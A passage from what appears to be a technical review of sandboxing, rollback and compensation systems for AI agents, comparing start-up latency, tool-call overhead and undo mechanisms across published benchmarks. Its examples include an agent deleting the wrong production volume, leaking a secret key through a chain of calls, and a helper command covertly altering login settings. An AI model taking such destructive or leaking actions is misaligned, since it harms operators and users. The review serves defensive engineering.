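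The runtime can cache compiled code, but this helps less if an agent keeps writing new programs. *Kirin* (2026), a system for managing WebAssembly services, started and stopped them faster than Docker containers but didn't improve the average response time. Agents also need shells, compilers and database clients, most of which are ordinary Linux programs that someone would have to rebuild for WebAssembly.

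### Start-up times compared

The table separates figures from people who developed or sell one of the systems they tested from those of other researchers.

| Mechanism | Developers and vendors | Other researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | 5 ms added (Wang and Zheng) | – |
| Docker container | About 260 ms (Wang and Zheng); 381 ms (Moore and Zenla) | About 100 ms (van Rijn and Rellermeyer); 1.01 s including removal (Young and colleagues) |
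| gVisor | – | About 190 ms (van Rijn and Rellermeyer); 1.12 s including removal (Young and colleagues) |
| Firecracker | 125 ms (Agache and colleagues) | 94 ms with a unikernel (Fiasco and colleagues); about 350 ms (van Rijn and Rellermeyer); 700–1,300 ms in production frameworks (*Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots*) |
| Kata | – | About 600 ms (van Rijn and Rellermeyer) |
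| WebAssembly | 6–188 ms (Fiasco and colleagues) | – |

The hardware and software versions differ, so small gaps between results mean little. The Firecracker times alone vary more than tenfold, which is a good reason to distrust any start-up time reported without saying when the timer started and stopped.

### Why computation is cheap and small files are expensive

A program that calculates prime numbers makes few system calls, and the processor runs its instructions directly even in a sandbox. gVisor's *Performance Guide* therefore reports no penalty for this kind of work, and van Rijn and Rellermeyer found nearly equal speeds on every platform they tested.

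If a tool call makes *k* system calls and the sandbox delays each by *δ*, the per-call overhead is roughly *c* = *kδ*, regardless of how much time the call spends on computation. Suppose the operations agent runs a script that opens one file and adds up file sizes from a listing. At the speed Young and colleagues measured for gVisor, opening the file adds about half a millisecond. A script that opens 20,000 files on the host takes about ten seconds longer, even if it does no more arithmetic.

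The amount of data per system call matters too. In the same experiments, gVisor was slow at reading a host file in small pieces but became competitive with an ordinary container at about one megabyte per read, because the fixed delay of each call was then small compared with the time needed to copy the data.

Coding agents often do the kind of work that sandboxing slows most. Google Cloud's examples are building software from source and running Python or Node.js programs with many imports, both of which open many files. Young and colleagues found that importing Python packages from the host usually took two to four times as long with gVisor as in an ordinary container. When they put the packages in a file system inside the Sentry, imports became 40–70% faster and sometimes beat the ordinary container. An operator can therefore avoid much of the delay by moving files into the sandbox, without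 weakening the isolation.

gVisor's guide distinguishes structural costs, such as intercepting system calls, from implementation costs, such as file-system code that needs improvement. Developers can reduce implementation costs over time, so it would be wrong to treat the 2019 figure for opening files as current. The structural costs will remain in some form.

Wang and Zheng's Redis result calls for similar caution because they obtained it with static rules only. Their sandbox can also capture a program's file changes so that the user can inspect or discard them. By default, this sends file operations through the supervisor, and the Redis test doesn't measure how much latency that adds.

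### Loading packages: the Readie experiments

For many agent scripts, creating the sandbox takes far less time than loading the software inside it. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a sandbox that needed three common Python packages and had none of its image stored locally. The sandbox was ready after 17.4 seconds, including 15.0 seconds spent downloading and unpacking the layer with the packages.

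A platform can avoid downloading packages by installing almost all the common ones in one large image, but Python still has to import them from disk. Restoring a snapshot of memory saved after the imports avoids that step too, but different scripts need different packages. Covering every combination of packages in two test collections would have required 1,308 snapshots totaling 279 GB.

Readie uses a small set of shared snapshots instead. To choose them, it analyses the packages imported by 15,299 data-science scripts, some from public sources and some written by language models. It estimates the time to serve a request *r* from a snapshot *c* as

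*T*(*r*, *c*) = *t*₀ + *αS*(*c*) + *R*(*r*, *c*).

Here *t*₀ is the fixed time to create the sandbox, *S*(*c*) is the size of the snapshot, *α* is the restore time per megabyte, and *R*(*r*, *c*) is the time to import any packages the snapshot lacks. In the tests, *t*₀ was 0.32 seconds and *α* was 0.0031 seconds per megabyte, so creating the sandbox and restoring a 100 MB snapshot took about 0.63 seconds. A larger snapshot leaves fewer packages to import but takes longer to restore, even for scripts that don't need all of it.

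The planning program adds snapshots one at a time, each time choosing the one that saves the most total time across the planning scripts. It stops when no remaining snapshot fits the storage budget or saves more time. When a new script arrives, Readie picks the snapshot with the lowest estimated time.

Sivaraman and colleagues tested the result on 1,535 other requests, each in a fresh gVisor container with eight processor cores and 8 GB of memory. Every method had 15 GB of storage.

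| Method | Total start-up time | Start-up plus running the code |
|---|---|---|
| Install packages for each request | 7.31 hours | 9.85 hours |
| One large shared image | 2.07 hours | 4.73 hours |
| One snapshot per combination of packages | 0.98 hours | 3.88 hours |
| Readie | 0.33 hours | 2.96 hours |

Readie started up 3 to 22 times faster than the other methods and was 1.3 to 3.3 times faster in total. The upper figures come from the comparison with installing packages for every request, which a service with a good image would avoid. Compared with the large shared image, Readie was 1.6 times faster in total. Its advantage over separate snapshots depended on the storage limit. When all the snapshots fit, they started about as fast as Readie but needed 14 times as much storage.

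Readie's average start-up time was 0.77 seconds on test requests from the same sources as the planning scripts. On 832 requests from a separately generated collection, it rose to 1.86 seconds, still half the average for separate snapshots.

The researchers also recorded an agent's work on 1,084 benchmark tasks and replayed its code in Readie and in the benchmarks' own sandboxes. The replay took 3.35 hours in Readie, compared with 4.40 hours in the benchmarks' sandboxes. These totals exclude the time the model needs to write the code, so a user would notice a proportionally smaller improvement. All the workloads were data science, whereas an agent that cleans up disks with ordinary system commands has far fewer packages to load.

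### Isolating a client for a remote service

All of these benchmarks time code inside the sandbox, where the operations agent's deletion tool does hardly any work. The tool builds a request, sends it to the cloud provider and waits for the reply. *Caging the Agents* puts gVisor's extra delay at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection. If the provider takes 300 milliseconds to respond, the sandbox makes the call less than 2% slower once it is running. The time objection is therefore weakest for this kind of tool, but the feasibility objection is strongest because the provider still deletes the volume when the request comes from a sandbox.

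Wang and Zheng's sandbox can run a command, show which files it changed and discard those changes. But it captures only effects on files, so a trial run of the deletion tool would still delete the volume. They suggest holding outgoing web requests until the user accepts the result, a form of delayed release.

Their sandbox can, however, filter web requests by method, host and path, which is more precise than blocking an address. If the provider puts the volume's identifier in the path, a rule can forbid deleting that volume and still allow deleting others. The filter can read encrypted requests only if the tool trusts a certificate from the sandbox. The rules don't cover the body of the request, where some services put the operation.

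## Timing traces of agents at work: the sandbox's share of the wait

Benchmarks give the delay that a sandbox adds to one operation. To find its share of a whole task, let *m* be the average time the model needs to produce a tool call, and *t* the average time the tool would need without a sandbox. With start-up time *s*, per-call overhead *c* and *n* calls, an agent that keeps one sandbox throughout needs

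total time = *s* + *n*(*m* + *t* + *c*).

If the agent creates a new sandbox for every call, *c* includes the start-up time. The formula assumes that calls run one after another. It also leaves out the model's final answer, but this omission makes little difference in a long task.

Timing traces log when each step of an agent's work began and ended, so they should show how large these terms are in practice. But the published results seem to conflict sharply. In one trace, preparing the sandbox and the agent takes up to 48% of task time, while in another, everything that runs inside the sandbox takes about 2%.

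### A long start-up for coding agents

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) timed 144 Claude Code runs on 111 coding tasks, using two models for 33 of them. Each task had its own container on a 24-core machine with 128 GB of memory. Initialisation took 31–48% of the task time, tool execution 13–24% and model reasoning 40–45%. Since tasks lasted 5.8 minutes on average with one model and 10.8 with the other, initialisation must have taken roughly two minutes or more, compared with about a second or less in the container benchmarks.

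Most of this time went into adapting the ownership of the files in the image, which the container software, Podman, has to do because it gives each container its own numbering of users. This step took longer for larger images, and the images ranged from 2.9 to 17.3 GB. Initialisation also included starting Claude Code and connecting it to the model, which a user without a sandbox would have to wait for too. The measurement excluded downloading the image, which can be the longest wait on a new machine.

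Zheng and colleagues add initialisation and tool execution together and attribute 55–60% of task time to the operating system. This share overstates the delay from sandboxing because it includes work that an unprotected machine would also have to do. Running a project's tests, for example, took 73% of shell time with one model and 45% with the other. The delay the sandbox does add is mostly a one-off, caused by very large images under one container program.

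### The time around a tool call

For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs of 43 developers' everyday work with Claude Code and Codex. For most tool calls, Codex records both the time from the model's request to the result and the time it attributes to execution. Subtracting the second from the first gives the time spent outside execution. Across 253,391 calls, this remainder had a median of 0.13 seconds and a 99th percentile of 10 seconds. It added up to 77.8 hours, or 18.6% of the total call time.

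A few long waits make up most of that total. If every call had the median remainder of 0.13 seconds, the total would be about 9 hours, or 2% of the call time. Nine calls in ten had a remainder of at most 0.24 seconds, so the slowest tenth must account for at least 80% of the 77.8 hours.

The remainder includes waiting for approval, scheduling, starting a shell and returning the output. Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals, by a person or an automatic check, cause the longest waits, since shell commands account for 64.1 of the 77.8 hours. This is plausible because the kind of command sandbox Codex uses takes milliseconds to set up. But they can't confirm it because the logs don't record approval times separately.

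The 18.6% therefore doesn't measure the delay a sandbox adds. It isn't an upper limit on that delay either, because a sandbox can also slow a running tool, for instance by delaying every file the tool opens, and Codex counts that time as execution.

### Traces in which the model dominates

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, gave language models a Docker container for problems in mathematics, science, long documents and instruction following. Running the models' commands took between 1.9% and 3.5% of the total time across the four models they timed, and 2.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2. These shares include any delay Docker added to the commands, so that delay was at most 3.5% of the total time for any of the four models.

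The conditions favoured a low figure. All tasks shared one image of about 1.1 GB, and none involved building or testing a large program. The models also ran on a single server that handled 64 queries at once, which may have lengthened the wait for the model. Cheng and colleagues do not report container creation time separately.

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) timed two agents that operate a desktop computer with simulated mouse clicks and key presses. On 39 tasks, model calls for planning and for checking the plan or its result took 87% of the time for one agent and 97% for the other. The clicks and key presses took 1.6% and 0.7%.

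These agents used GPT-4.1 and o3, both models from 2025. With a faster model, everything else would take up a larger share of the wait. The study also found that later steps can take three times as long as early ones, because each prompt includes the history of all previous steps. In the formula, *m* grows during a long task while *c* stays much the same, so a fixed overhead becomes a shrinking share of each step's time.

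### Why the shares differ

The four studies divide different quantities by different totals.

| Study | Share | What the time includes | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 31–48% | Preparing the container and starting the agent | The whole task |
| Zhu and colleagues | 18.6% | Approvals, scheduling and other time around a tool | Tool calls only |
| Cheng and colleagues | 1.9–3.5% | Running commands in the container | The whole query |
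| Abhyankar and colleagues | 0.7–1.6% | Mouse and keyboard actions | The whole task |

Converting the 18.6% from a share of tool time to a share of response time brings the figures closer. In the trace of Zhu and colleagues, tools took 59.8% of the time between a user's request and the answer, for Codex and Claude Code together. If that share holds for Codex alone, the 18.6% comes to about 11% of the response time. If every call had the median remainder, it would be a little over 1%.

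The type of work accounts for much of the remaining difference. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) timed three kinds of agent on one machine with the same model. Local tools took 62% of the time for answering questions from stored documents, 39% for coding and 10.5% for web search, where the agent mostly waited for remote services. Other measurements cover a similar range. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) puts the model's share of running time at 71–98%, and *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) puts tool execution at 13–48%, plus up to 9% for the harness.

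Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, compared ten applications and found that tools and environments took the largest or nearly the largest share of the time in five. They argue that any such result depends on the system that serves the agent as well as on the task. The same application can seem limited by its model or by its tools, depending on whether the model or the sandbox is slow.

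None of these studies ran the same work without a sandbox, and a high share for tools may only mean that the tests are slow. Choi and colleagues recorded the model's outputs once and then replayed them while the tools ran for real. Replaying one such recording both inside and outside a sandbox would measure *s* and *c* directly, without the variation from the model taking a different route each time.

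### A five-minute task and a phone call

Suppose a task takes 300 seconds without a sandbox and involves 50 tool calls, so the model and the tool together take an average of six seconds per call. A realistic overhead for a restricted process is 10 milliseconds per call. The median overhead in the Codex logs is close to 150 milliseconds, and starting a new tool container for every call typically adds two seconds each time.

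Suppose a caller asks a company's voice agent when a parcel will arrive. The agent makes one database query, which takes 20 milliseconds, and the model takes 0.6 seconds in total to request the query and begin its reply. These times are illustrative.

| Overhead per call | Added to the 300-second task | Added to the 0.62-second reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 0.5 s (0.2%) | 0.01 s (2%) |
| 150 ms | 7.5 s (2.5%) | 0.15 s (24%) |
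| 2 s | 100 s (33%) | 2 s (323%) |

Nobody would notice the 7.5 seconds in the long task. When Zheng and colleagues ran one coding task three times, it took 222, 259 and 402 seconds, only because the agent approached it differently each time. An extra 100 seconds would be noticeable, but that delay comes from starting a new sandbox for each call. Keeping one sandbox with the same two-second start-up would add two seconds to the task, plus whatever small overhead remained on each call.

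The caller would notice two seconds of silence and might notice 150 milliseconds. The objection that sandboxes add delay is therefore strongest for short, interactive work, which has few calls to spread the start-up time over. But a sandbox is also less useful for such work. If the company's own engineers wrote the query program and the model only fills in a parcel number, no model-written code runs, and a read-only credential protects the database without adding a noticeable delay.

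Published shares for database tools need careful interpretation for the same reason. *SPORK* (2026) reports that waiting for tools took 16% of the time on a benchmark with business databases, but each call had a simulated minimum of two seconds. A real query that returns in 20 milliseconds would take a far smaller share, and any sandbox overhead would be much larger relative to the query time.

### Starting fewer sandboxes, or starting them earlier

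The simplest remedy is to keep one sandbox for the whole session. This also preserves files and running programs between calls, which a coding agent needs anyway. The security drawback is that anything a malicious script leaves behind is still there for the next call.

A long-lived sandbox also occupies memory while idle. In the developers' logs, waiting for the person to read, think and type made up 92.3% of the session time, partly because some sessions stayed open for days. Zheng and colleagues measured about 185 MB of memory use for Claude Code alone, and a task's peak could reach 2 to 4 GB. They calculate that a machine with 128 GB can hold only 32 to 64 agents if it reserves the peak for each.

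A running sandbox also doesn't always contain what the agent will need. Sivaraman and colleagues examined 6,833 agent sessions and found that in 30.8% of them the agent imported new packages after its first turn. In those sessions, the last request for a new package came between the third and fourth turns on average. The operator can't prepare for all of these imports at the start, because the agent chooses each step only after seeing the result of the last one.

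Warm pools, such as Amazon's reserve of running virtual machines, help most where starting is slowest. *Firepool* (2026), which describes a warm pool of graphics processors at LinkedIn, reports a median start of 22.1 seconds even with the 12.2 GB image already on the machine, and 34.7 seconds at the 90th percentile. Scheduling the job and assigning a processor took a median of 3.8 seconds of this. But an idle graphics processor is expensive to keep in reserve, so the pool has to be small or well used.

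SpecBox tries to get most of the benefit with fewer idle sandboxes by predicting which one the agent will need. *SpecBox* (Zhang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) reports start-up times of two to four seconds for most of the 32 tool sandboxes measured, and about 20 seconds for the slowest. An ordinary harness starts the sandbox only after the model has finished writing its request. SpecBox reads the model's output as it appears and starts a sandbox as soon as the text suggests a particular tool.

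SpecBox makes this guess in two ways, either of which can trigger the start. One program looks for words typical of a tool and reacts once it has found two. Another compares the meaning of the text with descriptions of the tools, which is more accurate but takes longer. SpecBox also counts which sandboxes have followed which in earlier sessions. While one tool runs, it prepares at most one sandbox that is likely to be needed next, and only if the estimated probability is at least 60% and that sandbox is slow to start.

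If the guess comes *ℓ* seconds before the request is complete, the user waits only max(0, *s* − *ℓ*) for the sandbox. When the model writes for five more seconds after the guess, a two-second start adds no wait, but a 20-second start still adds 15 seconds. In the phone call, the model needs only 0.6 seconds, so prediction from its output would save little. Starting the voice agent's sandbox when the call connects would save more.

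Zhang and colleagues replayed 200 multi-step agent sessions on a 16-core server. In sessions of five to eight steps, SpecBox cut total start-up delay by a factor of 4.53 compared with starting sandboxes on demand. At 20 requests per second, the 99th percentile of session time fell from 257.2 to 88.7 seconds. SpecBox's peak memory was 49.4 GiB, compared with 80.6 GiB for keeping every sandbox running and 40.4 GiB for starting them on demand.

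The large gains appeared on a crowded server. When sandboxes started on demand, the start-up delay averaged less than four seconds per session at low load and more than 50 seconds at high load. In addition to prediction, SpecBox reuses earlier results when a new request closely resembles an old one, which saves both the start-up and the tool's work. Reuse is safe for a calculation, but not for a query about the state of a live system. If the operations agent checks the free disk space before and after deleting a volume, it needs a fresh answer each time. Zhang and colleagues restrict reuse to tools that always return the same result for the same input, which rules out most queries to production.

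Wrong guesses waste memory and can delay the right sandbox. When a single typical word was enough to trigger a start, 20 of 100 test runs prepared the wrong tool, and the average wait was 787 milliseconds. Requiring two words reduced the wrong guesses to 5 and the average wait to 323 milliseconds. Requiring three reduced the wrong guesses to 3 but raised the average wait to 622 milliseconds, because the sandbox started later.

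A wrong guess does not change anything in production, because SpecBox prepares the environment but runs no action with side effects until the model calls it. Starting the deletion tool's sandbox too early uses some memory but does not delete the volume.

### Sharing machines between idle sandboxes

Part of the cost of keeping sandboxes ready is financial. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of running three OpenAI models on a set of terminal tasks. Processor time and memory for the sandboxes made up 16.4% of the total for GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% for the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. As models get cheaper, the sandbox becomes a larger part of the bill even if it causes no delay.

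Since most sandboxes are idle while the model writes, an operator can put more of them on a machine than it could run at full load. But if several agents start heavy work at the same moment, they slow each other down. This is worse than a delay for an agent trying to make a program faster, because the agent may blame the program for slowness caused by the crowded machine.

TideSand reduces this risk by controlling when each tool call begins. It sits between the agent and the model, uses recent calls to estimate how much processor time the next one will need, and holds the model's request until the machine has enough capacity. When memory runs short, it moves the memory of waiting sandboxes to disk and restores it before their next call. If the machine still becomes overloaded, TideSand stops selected calls, returns their sandboxes to a snapshot and runs the calls again later.

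TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as a policy of reserving the full resources for every sandbox. To check whether sharing distorted the results, Li and colleagues took programs that an agent had already finished optimising and scored them again under each policy. On machines that simply accepted too many sandboxes, the scores differed from those on reserved machines by 77% on average. With TideSand they differed by 4%, compared with 1% between two runs on reserved machines.

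The snapshots and repeated work used less than 2% of the processor time. The other overhead is the delay before a tool call begins. Li and colleagues point out that the agent can't distinguish this delay from a slow model, but a person on the telephone would still have to wait. TideSand therefore suits long research and coding tasks much better than live conversation.

Its overload handling also creates a problem for tools that act on production systems. If it stops a call just after the tool has sent a payment, the restored agent receives the same request again and may pay a second time. Li and colleagues rolled back at most 0.44% of calls in their tests, which all used benchmark tasks. An operator whose tools make live payments or deletions would have to exempt those tools from rollback or make sure the outside service recognises repeated requests.

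## Experiments with undoing and delaying an agent's actions

TideSand rolls a sandbox back to relieve a crowded machine. Other systems do so to reverse a mistake, and some also delay an agent's effects outside the sandbox or try to compensate for them later. Their developers have published experiments that quantify both objections, although most of the measurements concern changes inside the sandbox.

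### Copying the project before each command

The simplest design treats every command as a small transaction on the agent's files. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, describes a prototype that works in four steps:

1. Classify the command. Read-only commands, such as listing a directory, run at once. Commands on a list of destructive ones, such as formatting a disk, return an error without running.
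2. Before any other command, copy the whole project directory.
3. Run the command and read its exit code, the number with which a program reports success or failure.
4. If the code reports failure, restore the copy and tell the agent. If it reports success, delete the copy.

This protects the project from commands that break off halfway, such as a failed installation, but not from commands that successfully do the wrong thing. If the agent deletes the wrong folder without triggering an error, the sandbox throws away its only copy of the lost files.

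Yan tested the prototype on a 250 MB Python project, with 20 attempts in each of four categories: read-only commands, forbidden commands, commands that fail and valid changes. All 80 attempts ended as intended. The suite had only ten scenarios, so many attempts were presumably repeats. This is good evidence that the prototype follows its own rules, but weak evidence of how it handles destructive commands missing from the list, such as a short script that deletes the same files.

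Installing a package took 4.69 seconds directly and 6.51 seconds in the sandbox. Yan reports the 1.82-second difference as an overhead of 14.5%, but it is 39% of the direct time.

The absolute delay is more informative than either percentage because it comes mostly from copying the project and depends little on the command. At the same speed, a 2.5 GB project would take about 18 seconds to copy, even before a command that changes one line. On the small project, ten commands in a five-minute task would add about 18 seconds in total, or 6%. Snapshots could avoid much of this delay. Yan's test machine stored the project on ZFS, a file system that can take snapshots without copying everything, but the prototype made full copies so that it would also run on other file systems.

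Yan acknowledges that restoring a snapshot of files cannot "un-send" a web request, and concludes that the sandbox would need an inverse for every request it permits.

### Saving files and memory together

A copy of the project also leaves out running programs. If the harness restores only the files, a Python session may still hold data from a version that no longer exists, while a session restored without its files may read ones that have changed since. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that restores both to the same moment. It was built for coding agents that try several solutions and return to an earlier point when one fails.

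Little changes between two steps of such an agent, so DeltaBox saves only the changes. In the runs that Dong and colleagues recorded, an average step changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data.

For files, it uses a stack of layers in which only the top one accepts writes. To save a state, it freezes the top layer and puts an empty one above it. To restore a state, it switches back to the saved stack and adds a new empty layer. Linux already has a layered file system, but its stack is fixed when mounted, so changing the layers would mean closing every open file. Dong and colleagues modified it to switch layers while programs keep their files open.

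To save the state of the agent's memory, DeltaBox makes a frozen duplicate of the agent's process. The two processes share memory at first, and the kernel copies a block only when one of them writes to it. DeltaBox restores the saved state by duplicating the frozen process. It also writes the process to disk in the background, in case it later has to discard the frozen duplicate to free memory.

A coordinator keeps the process and its files consistent. It saves their state only after the agent finishes an action, and it lets a restored process continue only after the matching files are in place.

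The table compares DeltaBox with other methods. The ranges are general figures that Dong and colleagues list, and the single values are averages from their tests. E2B and CubeSandbox are agent sandboxes based on small virtual machines.

| Method | What it saves | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Btrfs or LVM snapshot | Files | 10–100 ms | 10 ms–1 s |
| Firecracker snapshot | Memory | 200 ms–2 s | 120–700 ms |
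| Firecracker with a disk snapshot | Both | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
| E2B | Both | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | Both | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| DeltaBox | Both | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

The tested Firecracker set-up restores more slowly than the listed range because it must first merge a chain of saved differences. If DeltaBox has discarded the frozen duplicate, it restores from disk in 9.3 milliseconds.

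The 10.8 milliseconds for saving usually add no delay for the user, because DeltaBox saves while the agent waits for the model. Dong and colleagues replayed 12 recorded runs on three of the systems. Compared with the time the model and the agent's actions needed alone, runs took 1–2% longer with DeltaBox, 64–86% longer with E2B, and 74–104% longer with CubeSandbox. These are the developers' own results, for a kind of search that saves and restores about 27 times per run. An agent that works straight through a task and rolls back once would gain far less.

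Part of the speed comes from weaker separation. E2B and CubeSandbox usually give each line of exploration its own virtual machine, whereas DeltaBox runs many of them in one machine with a shared kernel. DeltaBox also saves only the files in the task's own directory, so a rollback doesn't undo changes elsewhere in the machine. The frozen duplicates also take up memory, and without a limit, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 saves.

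A separate process in the sandbox holds the network connections, so the agent's connection to the model survives a restore. Dong and colleagues note that this process does not undo anything on the remote systems. Fast rollback is therefore risky when a step in the agent's search charges a customer, because a search with 28 restores could repeat the charge many times.

### Holding back a whole task

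Cordon combines rollback inside the sandbox with delayed release of effects outside it. Its commit rule requires the software to tell a valid task from an invalid one. *Cordon* shows why this is difficult with the example of an agent investigating an outage. The agent reads a log that happens to contain a secret key, summarises the log, and drafts a message to the engineers' chat channel. Each call is reasonable on its own, but together they may publish the key.

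Cordon intercepts every tool call. It writes file changes to a shadow copy of the workspace, where only the agent can see them. It queues messages, uploads and other outside effects, and stores each one with its destination, content and a key that prevents Cordon from sending it twice.

Meanwhile, Cordon builds a lineage graph, a record of which results the agent derived from which earlier ones. In the example, the graph links the log to the summary and the summary to the message. These links connect the message to a secret even if the agent encoded the key, in which case a filter that searches outgoing text for the key would miss it.

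The commit check then examines the whole task for paths from secrets to unauthorised destinations and for sensitive changes based on untrusted content. It also checks that any human approval covers this action, destination and time. A policy can limit how many files a task may delete. If the task passes, Cordon copies the file changes into the real workspace and releases the queue. Otherwise it discards both.

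These rules are better suited to stopping leaks and mass deletions than the operations agent's mistake. To stop the agent from deleting one wrong storage volume, the company would probably have to add its own rule, such as allowing deletion only if no program has used the volume in the past month.

The main experiment covered 45 risky workflows in areas such as coding, customer support and office work. With no protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Cordon stopped all of these actions. Defences modelled on existing products and methods, such as prompt filters, tool permissions, sandbox rules and output filters, stopped 14 before the action became final, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26.

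In one workflow, a routine helper command secretly added a line to the remote login settings. In another, a clean-up command deleted many files inside the permitted workspace, which a sandbox's file rules would allow.

Cordon's perfect score should carry much less weight because its developers built the test suite themselves. The suite pairs each of nine types of defence with each of five types of risk, and those risks correspond closely to the rules Cordon checks. The score of 14 blocked cases likewise comes from the developers' own adaptations of other defences. The experiment is therefore better evidence that checking a whole task can catch combinations that single-call checks miss than evidence of any rate of protection in practice.

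All 45 workflows were also harmful, so they can't show how often Cordon interrupts harmless work. On subsets of two ordinary benchmarks, the agent did about as well with Cordon (90.0% and 100%) as without it (87.5% and 100%). These scores are reassuring about task completion, but they don't show how many approvals a user would have to give along the way.

### A faster agent that does less

*Cordon* reports that its system reduced mean task time by 24.6–27.9%, excluding time spent waiting for approval. The results differ when those waits are included.

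| Response to a risky action | Mean task time | Change | Calls to the model, all workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.55 s | – | 162 |
| Approve every action | 31.35 s | +22.7% | 119 |
| Reject every action | 23.64 s | −7.5% | 125 |
| Mixed | 31.12 s | +21.8% | 127 |

The saving comes from fewer calls to the model. When Cordon stops a harmful task early, the agent doesn't go on to build commands and reason about their results. A harmless task has no such steps to cut. This explains the saving better when actions are rejected than when they are approved. An approved task should be able to continue, yet the agent made the fewest calls when every action was approved.

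The same measurements suggest that Cordon's own work took roughly four seconds per task, or 22–23% of the total time excluding approval waits. Model time fell by more than that on these short tasks, but on a harmless task of similar length, the user might wait about four seconds longer.

The approvals were also quick. The difference between the two sets of figures implies about 12 seconds of waiting per task when every action was approved. An engineer in a meeting may take half an hour to respond, and the outside effects stay in the queue until then.

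Rolling back took a median of 4.17 milliseconds across 15 trials of five scripted failures, and the agent's work could resume correctly in all 15. Many coding agents rely on Git, a version-control program, to undo changes. Its ordinary restore command took 11 milliseconds but left a median of 73 differences, because it ignores files it isn't tracking. Adding a clean-up command removed them, and work could then resume in 12 of 15 trials. The other three failed because Git had not restored the files' access permissions.

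This speed depends on work done in advance. Cordon copies the workspace into a temporary directory before running a command, which takes longer for a large project, as it does in Yan's prototype. The 4.17 milliseconds are also not comparable with DeltaBox's 1.9 because DeltaBox restores running processes as well as files.

Cordon's guarantees cover only calls that pass through it and have effects it can observe. It blocks opaque plug-ins or records them as boundary breaches. After Cordon releases a message, it keeps only a record for use in an audit or a compensating action.

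### Finding an action that compensates

When an effect has already gone out, the harness needs to know which tool could compensate for it and what to tell that tool. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, present an add-on for agent software that looks for this information in three places, in a fixed order:

1. The settings of the agent, where its developer may have paired a booking tool with a cancellation tool.
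2. The tool's description on the MCP server. Perera and colleagues add a field to it that names the compensating tool, which the protocol's four standard hints lack.
3. The language model, which RAC asks to pick a suitable tool from those available.

The compensating tool also needs the right inputs. To cancel a flight, it needs the confirmation number that the booking tool returned. The developer can specify where to find that number. Otherwise, RAC prompts the model to find it in the record of earlier calls.

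RAC keeps a log of every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the error looks temporary, then prompts the model for an alternative tool. If that fails too, it goes through the log and compensates for the completed actions, starting with those that depend on others. Finally, it adds a report to the agent's conversation listing the actions it compensated for.

If RAC finds no compensating tool for an action, it treats the action by default as having had no side effects, which is dangerous for production systems. Perera and colleagues defend this default because printing text, for example, has no inverse, and an error after every such call would disrupt normal work. But deleting a storage volume may have no inverse because the loss is permanent, and RAC would skip the deletion during a rollback as if it had been harmless. The filter of Kang and colleagues is safer because it refuses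 such calls.

If a compensation fails, RAC stops the rollback and reports the error to the user. Earlier actions it has not yet reached remain in effect. RAC also cannot undo only part of a task, so it may cancel a good hotel booking because of a problem with the car.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with an ordinary agent, the same agent with written instructions on recovery, and SagaLLM, which has a model plan the task and its compensations in advance. On a benchmark that simulates customer service, RAC succeeded in 97% of airline tasks, 100% of retail tasks and 99% of telecom tasks. The ordinary agent reached 82%, 90% and 45%. SagaLLM did about as well as RAC, with 97%, 98% and 100%.

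These rates count an agent as successful if it declines a task without leaving side effects. This matters most in the telecom tasks, where SagaLLM completed 2% and RAC completed 99%. RAC also took longer there, 58 seconds compared with SagaLLM's 32.

The benchmark tasks themselves describe possible failures, so Perera and colleagues wrote three tasks with failures the agent could not expect. Each system attempted each task three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model.

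| Unexpected failure | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

RAC clearly performed better, but each task was attempted only three times, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before running it. The machine tasks also hardly test compensation, because RAC solved them mainly by retrying or giving up cleanly, with almost no compensating actions.

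The flight task is the best test of undoing completed work, because the agent has to cancel two completed bookings after the third one fails. When Perera and colleagues repeated the task with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, RAC and every other system failed all three attempts. Overall, RAC succeeded at this rollback in two of six attempts. Perera and colleagues attribute the poorer results with the stronger model to hallucination.

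In most tests, including this one, the language model had to find the compensating tools and their inputs. This suits developers who don't want to change their agents, but it makes recovery depend on the model's guess. Perera and colleagues also tried pairs that a developer had declared by hand, but they report those results only for other tasks, so it is unclear whether declared pairs would have saved the flight bookings.

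### When the outcome of a call is unknown

Compensation requires that the harness can determine which actions took effect. Suppose the operations agent has deleted the wrong volume and asks the provider to create a new one from last night's copy, but the connection breaks before a reply arrives. The provider may never have received the request, may have created the volume, or may still be creating it.

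*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents software for running agents that records this uncertainty as an explicit status. Before sending a request, the software permanently records the intended action. Afterwards it marks the action as committed, failed or unknown. If it crashes between sending and marking, it finds the unfinished record when it restarts and marks the action as unknown. It never resends a request merely because no answer arrived.

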